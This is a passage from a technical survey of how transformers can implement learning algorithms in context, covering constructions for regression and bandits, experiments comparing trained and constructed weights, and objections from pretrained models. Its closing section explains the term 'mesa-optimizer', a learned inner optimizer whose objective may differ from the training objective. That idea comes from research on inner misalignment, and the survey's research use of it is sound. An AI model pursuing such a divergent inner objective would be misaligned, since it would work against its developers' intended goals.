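where the sum covers past actions. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose the actions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with λ = c = 1. If the first has earned a total of 4.5 in eight attempts, its estimate is 0.5 and its bonus is 1/3. The untried second action has an estimate of 0 but a bonus of 1, so LinUCB tries it next.

The network approximates a softened version of this rule, using attention with max(0, a) as in Bai and colleagues' constructions. Its depth grows roughly like √T for T rounds, because the ridge problem's condition number κ can grow in proportion to T and accelerated gradient descent needs about √κ steps. Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, takes a similar depth. It also requires a matrix square root, which the network approximates with a ratio of polynomials.

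For problems with changing states, Lin and colleagues construct a softened version of UCB-VI, a planning algorithm. It estimates the transition probabilities from past episodes, adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and works backwards from the last step of an episode to the first. With H steps per episode, this takes 2H + 8 layers, or 28 for H = 10. But the layers are very wide. With ten states, four actions and 100 past episodes, the bounds are about 4,000 entries per token and 40 million hidden units per MLP, ignoring constants. Wang and colleagues object that the construction is too complicated and that there is no evidence that training produces it.

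Lin and colleagues analyse training by imitation. A network that learns to copy an algorithm's actions approaches that algorithm. If the training data instead show the optimal action for each task, the network approaches Thompson sampling. This is because the optimal action is uncertain given the history, so the network's best prediction is the probability that each action is optimal. But for LinUCB, the bound on the reward lost through imperfect imitation falls to the level of the algorithm's own losses only after about T^6.5 A³ training histories, where T is the number of rounds and A is the number of actions. With 200 rounds and ten actions, that is about 10¹⁸ histories, ignoring constants and logarithms.

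## What a construction shows about trained networks

A construction proves that some set of weights carries out an algorithm. People often cite such proofs to support a much larger claim, that language models learn from their prompts by gradient descent. Two other claims lie between these two, and each of the four claims needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | How far it has got |
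|---|---|---|
| Existence: some weights compute the algorithm | A proof | Settled for many algorithms and several kinds of attention |
| Optimality: those weights minimise the training loss | A theorem that compares them with all other weights of the same network | Proved for one layer of linear attention, with partial results for deeper networks |
| Training: training arrives at those weights | A convergence proof, or a comparison of trained and constructed weights | Proved for one linear layer from special starting weights; good experimental evidence for small linear networks, weaker with softmax |
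| Use: a large pretrained model relies on the algorithm | Changes to the model's activations that alter its answers as the algorithm predicts | Open |

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that showing self-attention layers can carry out gradient descent does little to show that trained networks do so. The networks in the regression experiments were trained only on regression prompts, while language models train on text that seldom has this form. Even a complete account of how regression networks train would therefore describe a different kind of network from a language model.

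### Constructed weights as the best weights

Ahn and colleagues prove that one linear attention layer reaches the lowest possible training loss when the layer's weights implement a step of preconditioned gradient descent. Their theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, Gaussian hidden weights and noiseless labels, and it does not rule out other layer weights that reach the same loss by a different method. Mahankali and colleagues rule this out for noisy labels and inputs with identity covariance, proving that any layer weights with the lowest loss make the layer take one gradient step.

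"One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner with One ..." also shows that this result comes partly from the architecture. Even when a nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random weights, generates the labels in the training prompts, the best layer still takes one gradient step on a *linear* regression. The paper attributes this to the layer's inability to use more complex structure in the labels. The theorem therefore shows only that a gradient step beats the other computations one linear self-attention layer can do, which do not include exact least squares or ridge regression.

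Ahn and colleagues prove a similar result for two layers and inputs with identity covariance, but they restrict the weights to a form that leaves the inputs unchanged and uses symmetric preconditioners. Every network of that form already carries out preconditioned gradient descent, so the theorem only establishes which preconditioners are best. For more layers, they find points where the loss is flat or nearly flat. In their 2023 experiments with three layers, the loss at such points was close to zero, which suggests that these points may be the best weights but does not prove it.

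### Whether training arrives there

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove that training can reach the optimum for one linear layer. The optimality theorem does not guarantee this, because the training loss is not convex. They assume Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels, an unlimited supply of prompts, and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under these assumptions, the layer converges to the preconditioner found by Ahn and colleagues.

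The theorem's main restriction is on the starting weights, which must be small and already zero in every block that is zero in the construction for W_0 = 0. For ten examples in ten dimensions with identity covariance, their scale must be less than about 0.55. The theorem therefore shows that training finds the right preconditioner and step size, but not that it removes unwanted blocks. Zhang and colleagues leave other starting weights to future work.

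The trained layer's step size also depends on the prompt length used in training. For ten examples in ten dimensions, the best step size is 10/21, or about 0.48. On an extremely long prompt, a step of size 1 would recover the hidden weights, but the layer still uses 10/21, which leaves (11/21)², or 27 per cent, of the squared error. Zhang and colleagues' general bound also shows that longer test prompts alone cannot bring the error to zero.

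In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues compared trained weights with constructed ones. They trained one layer of linear attention on prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions, and built another from Proposition 1, choosing its step size by a search over 10,000 training tasks. On 10,000 new tasks, the two layers' predictions agreed almost perfectly, and so did the derivatives of those predictions with respect to the query. Both layers are linear in the query, so these derivatives are the regression weights that each layer has in effect learned from the prompt.

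Similar outputs can come from different algorithms, so they made further checks:

- **Interpolation.** After correcting for scale, they averaged the trained and constructed weights. The averaged layer had the same loss as the originals. Averaging two unrelated solutions would normally damage a network, because its output depends on products of weights.
- **Shifted inputs.** They widened the range of the inputs, and separately enlarged the hidden weights. The trained, constructed and averaged layers again had the same loss. All of them got much worse on larger inputs, for which the step size was too long.

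The shared failure is better evidence than the shared success, since any accurate method would do well on ordinary prompts. The match in the weights is also evidence. The two matrix products that define this layer have 242 entries, and 121 of them affect the answer when the query's label slot starts at zero. The construction fixes all 121 apart from the step size and the free choice of scale. The experiment also goes a little beyond the theorems, since it used uniform rather than Gaussian inputs and trained with the standard optimiser Adam.

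### Deeper networks and softmax

The same tests had a different result for the deeper networks of 2022, which ended up with GD++ instead of plain gradient descent. Their implied weights were close to those of plain gradient descent early in training but then moved away. For the five-layer networks, averaging trained and constructed weights no longer preserved the loss, at least with the simple correction for scale.

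Von Oswald and colleagues arrived at GD++ after plain gradient descent had failed to fit, and GD++ has extra numbers to adjust, so its fit could be questioned. But ten numbers are very few for a five-layer network, and Lutz and colleagues later reached the same rule by pruning networks trained on a broader task. Stacking Proposition 1 gives a valid five-step construction, yet training found something better, so proving that a construction exists does not establish that a trained network uses it.

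Networks with softmax and normalisation matched the theory less closely. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tested such networks on noiseless problems with 20 examples in five dimensions. The squared error levelled off at around 10⁻⁸ and differed little between 32 and 64 layers, while gradient descent continued to almost a million times greater precision. If each layer took a gradient step, extra layers should have kept reducing the error. When the labels were made ten times larger, the squared error of a 12-layer network grew by a factor of 10⁸. A method that is linear in the labels, such as a fixed number of gradient steps from zero, would multiply it by only 100.

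Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to multiplication, which gradient descent needs and a single softmax head cannot perform exactly. Linear attention can, but standard training only reduced its error to about 10⁻⁵. With a procedure that reduces noise in training, they taught linear attention to reproduce gradient steps to near the limit of 32-bit precision. The training targets were the steps themselves, so the network did not have to discover the algorithm. These results are strong evidence that trained softmax networks do not carry out exact gradient descent, though such networks could still carry out an approximate version that works within the range of the training data.

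Results from other tests with changed prompts need to be interpreted with similar care. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites work by Hill and colleagues showing that transformers trained on least squares failed when the distribution of prompts changed, and treats this as a sign of memorisation. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports more mixed results. Its models could adapt to hidden weights from outside the training region if the training tasks were varied enough, whereas earlier studies found that models failed when the inputs changed or when the new hidden weights were orthogonal to all those in training.

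A failure of this kind rules out exact least squares, which works for any inputs that vary enough, but not a gradient step with a fixed preconditioner. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a step fails when the covariance of the inputs changes. It is more useful to compare the network's errors with those of the proposed algorithm on the same unusual prompts. Zhang and Cao mention a 2024 study that did this with adversarial prompts, which are designed to cause errors. These prompts transferred poorly between transformers and classical regression methods, and also between transformers trained from different random starts, so even networks with the same training may behave differently on unusual prompts.

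### Rival descriptions of the same computation

A construction is weak evidence about a trained network because so many different constructions exist. *Transformers as Statisticians* alone gives weights for ridge regression, the Lasso and several other methods. Even linear attention has competing constructions. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) uses a masked version to compute the least-squares formula directly for simple regression, which has a single input variable. If each of these proofs counted as evidence that trained networks use the algorithm it describes, the proofs would support incompatible conclusions.

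*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) offers a competing account based on belief propagation instead of regression. Belief propagation estimates probabilities in a network of related statements by repeatedly updating each statement's probability using those of its neighbours. Coppola proves that every transformer whose MLPs use the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), performs a weighted form of belief propagation, one round per layer. The proof, checked in the proof language Lean, holds for trained, random or constructed weights.

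That generality is a problem here, as it was with the dual form, because a description that fits random weights cannot explain what training has added. Coppola also gives explicit weights for exact belief propagation on a specified network of statements, and proves that a sigmoid transformer must have weights of this kind if it computes exact probabilities for all inputs. This narrower result is more useful here because a researcher can check whether a trained model has those weights.

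When one layer carries out a single gradient step from zero weights, its computation can also be described as kernel smoothing without the division by total similarity. It can equally be described as associative recall, in which the layer stores each label under its input and retrieves a mixture of labels weighted by how well each input matches the query. All three descriptions give the same output for every prompt, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish them.

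Von Oswald and colleagues discuss the link to kernel smoothing but also describe their mechanism as significantly different from associative memory. The two differ only from the second step onwards, or when the starting weights are not zero. In the running example, a second gradient step lowers the prediction from 1 to 2/3, while a second recall of the original labels would raise it to 2.

### What existence does establish

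An existence proof can refute a claim of impossibility. For example, one explicit setting of the weights is enough to show that a network with fixed weights can fit a new regression, rather than only recall what it learned in training. The refutation applies only to the architecture in the proof, as the difficulty of multiplication in softmax attention shows.

A construction also puts an upper bound on the depth a task requires. If K gradient steps solve a regression, K layers of linear attention are enough, and the Newton-type constructions need fewer layers for badly conditioned prompts. Layer counts can also help rule out explanations, as they did for Akyürek and colleagues' nine-layer chain. A K-layer network that beats the best K steps of plain gradient descent must be doing something other than plain gradient descent.

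A construction is most useful for its predictions about the inside of a network. Proposition 1 predicts which blocks of the weight matrices are zero. Its stacked version predicts that the context label slots hold residuals after each layer while the inputs stay the same. GD++ instead predicts that the inputs change in a way that evens out the curvature.

A researcher can test such predictions by changing a value inside the network. After the first layer of the running example, the third label slot holds 0. Suppose the researcher changes it to 1 before the second layer runs. The query's score with the third example is 3, so the second layer should add an extra 3/3 = 1 to the prediction, making it 5/3 instead of 2/3. If a trained network gave a different answer, this account of its second layer would be wrong, however well its usual predictions matched gradient descent.

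### Networks trained to predict the next token

In most of the regression experiments, the network is trained to solve a regression in every prompt. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, a 2023 follow-up by von Oswald and others, moves closer to language models by training networks to predict the next item of a sequence. The sequences are still artificial. In the simplest case, each sequence has its own hidden matrix W⋆, which turns each observation s_t into the next, s_(t+1) = W⋆ s_t, apart from noise.

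A network could learn W⋆ from the sequence by minimising

½ Σ_i ‖s_(i+1) − Φ s_i‖²,

where Φ is its current estimate and the sum covers the observations so far. Each pair of neighbours is then a context example, with the earlier observation as the input and the later one as the label. This leads to several predictions, which the researchers tested in networks of different kinds:

- **Copying.** The first layer should bring neighbouring observations together in one token. In trained softmax networks it did: the first layer attended mainly to the current and previous tokens, and a linear readout could recover the previous observation almost perfectly from its output.
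- **One gradient step.** When the tokens already contained both observations, the weights of a single linear layer nearly matched the construction.
- **Gradual improvement.** In deeper networks, later layers should contain better predictions and inputs with more even curvature. Linear readouts found both, with linear attention and with softmax.
- **Nearly linear attention.** The researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. With enough input dimensions, this made little difference from the second layer onwards. It failed for the first layer, where copying needs the softmax.

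The gradual improvement is the least specific of these findings. A readout fitted separately at each layer tends to improve with depth in almost any network, because later layers build on earlier ones. Fu and colleagues also refit the readout at each layer in their layer-by-layer comparison. The readout for inputs with more even curvature is a better test, since few other explanations would predict that quantity.

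The follow-up also compares the regression account with an induction head, a two-layer mechanism that finds similar earlier items and copies what came after them. Its second layer is a softmax kernel smoother. When the researchers increased the number of dimensions and lengthened the sequences in proportion, the smoother's predictions got worse, while those of regularised least squares changed little. This difference gives a way to tell apart descriptions that coincide for a single linear layer. The error of softmax networks with three and seven layers fell with sequence length almost exactly as in a construction with the same number of steps. The construction's step sizes had been tuned for accuracy, not to imitate the networks.

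The researchers gave the trained networks ordinary regression prompts, with inputs and labels in separate tokens. The error rose at first, then fell as the prompts got longer, even though the networks had never trained on this task. The early rise occurred because the copying layer also pairs each label with the next, unrelated input. Language models sometimes show a similar early rise, and the theory provides one possible explanation.

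This is the best evidence that ordinary next-token training can produce something like the constructed algorithms. But fitting a linear model is close to the ideal strategy for these sequences, which is not true of text.

### Objections from pretrained language models

In 2023, Shen and colleagues examined two pretrained language models, LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, and some of their objections concern the form of the constructed weights. If LLaMA's layers followed Proposition 1, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in W_K and W_Q would be zero, but LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. The projection P contains the number of examples N, which is not known in advance. GPT-J's ability to learn from prompts also stayed steady during a period of training when its weights kept changing, whereas a construction specifies one set of weights.

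These objections are evidence against a trained network being a literal copy of Proposition 1, but not against it running the same algorithm. Multiplying W_K and W_Q by the same rotation can make both matrices dense without changing any attention score, so sparsity is a poor test. Movement in the individual matrices is also a poor test, because many settings of them give the same output. The fixed N is not essential either, because softmax adjusts to the prompt length by itself.

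Their argument about order is stronger. Full-batch gradient descent ignores the order of the examples, but the order affects a language model's answers. In a test on LLaMA-7B with eight examples in ten different orders, the answers varied more with the order when the examples were in the prompt than when the model was finetuned on them, even with kinds of finetuning that depend on the order. The causal mask may be part of the explanation, since it makes a stack of constructed layers depend on the order too. But a model whose answers depend on the order for this reason is not running ordinary gradient descent on the whole batch.

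Shen and colleagues then compared prompting with finetuning on four text classification datasets, using up to eight examples. They finetuned either the whole model or only W_V in one layer, and compared the ten most likely next tokens. The predictions from prompting and finetuning agreed less than those from two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Finetuning also needed far more data than prompting. On news articles, its accuracy was 42 per cent with eight examples and 69 per cent with 512.

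This is good evidence against prompting amounting to finetuning the model. The constructions describe a different process, in which the network fits a small temporary model to its own internal features and leaves its trained weights unchanged. Shen and colleagues tried to cover this case by finetuning W_V, but that still changes trained weights, and they acknowledge that they could not search all possible inner models. They also concede that a universal equivalence, for every pretrained model and every task, may be too strong a hypothesis to test.

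The earlier evidence on the other side is also weak. In 2022 Dai, Sun and colleagues found that prompting shifted a model's internal outputs in a direction closer to that of finetuning than random changes did. But prompting and finetuning both improve the model's answers, and random changes usually don't, so we would expect some similarity whatever the mechanism.

A more basic difficulty is that a model learns nothing new from many language prompts. Given "France → Paris, Germany →", it answers "Berlin" because it learned this fact in training. The example only shows which question to answer, whereas the examples in a regression prompt contain all the information about the hidden weights. Shen and colleagues suggest that language models may recognise the task and then rely on what they already know. Gradient descent could still be involved in answering language prompts, but the constructions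 do not specify the features or the loss, so somebody would have to identify them.

More recently, Dai and colleagues tested the pretrained model Qwen-3-1.7B in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, the 2026 study of hidden Markov sequences. They first checked whether a linear readout could recover an algorithm's intermediate results from the model's activations. They then altered those activations to match a different sequence and checked whether the prediction changed accordingly.

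The two tests often disagreed. When the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols revealed little about it, an estimate of the state could be read from the first three layers. Yet replacing the whole activation there did not steer the prediction, presumably because later layers gathered the information again from other positions. Statistics about pairs of neighbouring symbols were also readable, but changing them affected the prediction only when the latest symbol almost revealed the state. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the estimate was readable, but no replacement steered the prediction. A readout alone therefore cannot show that a model uses an algorithm.

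The most effective interventions were based on a linear model that predicts the next symbol from the last few. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models appear to learn "gradient-descent-like approximations" over a short window. The experiments support the short window better than they support gradient descent. Their class of linear models includes some fitted by gradient descent and one fitted by ridge regression, and the interventions changed the resulting predictions, not the steps of the fitting. The fitted weights were also easier to read in the early and late layers than in the middle, whereas a simple stack of gradient steps would suggest steady progress from layer to layer.

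### What "mesa-optimizer" means here

Von Oswald and colleagues wrote that trained transformers become mesa-optimizers, meaning that the networks learn models by gradient descent in their forward pass. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 for a trained network that is itself an optimizer. Ordinary training is the base optimizer, which adjusts the network's weights. The mesa-optimizer runs inside the network and optimizes its own objective, which may differ from the training objective.

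The claim has two parts. The first is that the forward pass optimises something. The construction directly supports this, because with the right weights each layer reduces the squared error on the context examples, provided the step size suits the prompt. But this is optimisation only in a modest sense, since the layers never calculate the loss or check that it has fallen, and the number of steps is fixed. Hubinger and colleagues had in mind a search guided by an explicitly represented objective, and it is debatable whether a layer that only computes residuals qualifies.

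The other part is that training produced this process without anyone designing it. A construction cannot be evidence for that, because a person chose its weights. The evidence comes from comparing trained weights with constructed ones and from the experiments with next-token prediction. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* uses the term to stress that the process is "acquired through training, as opposed to being inherent to the model". By this definition, DeltaNet and, despite its name, the Mesa layer are not mesa-optimizers, because their designers built the regression in.

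The inner and outer objectives differ slightly in these networks. The layers reduce the error on the context examples, while training rewards accuracy on the query. When labels are noisy, fitting the examples perfectly would make the query's prediction worse, so the best single layer takes a shorter step. But the inner objective concerns only the regression weights for one prompt, which disappear when the forward pass ends. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed the extension to language models as a hypothesis, and expected their findings on linear attention to "only explain a limited part of a complex process".
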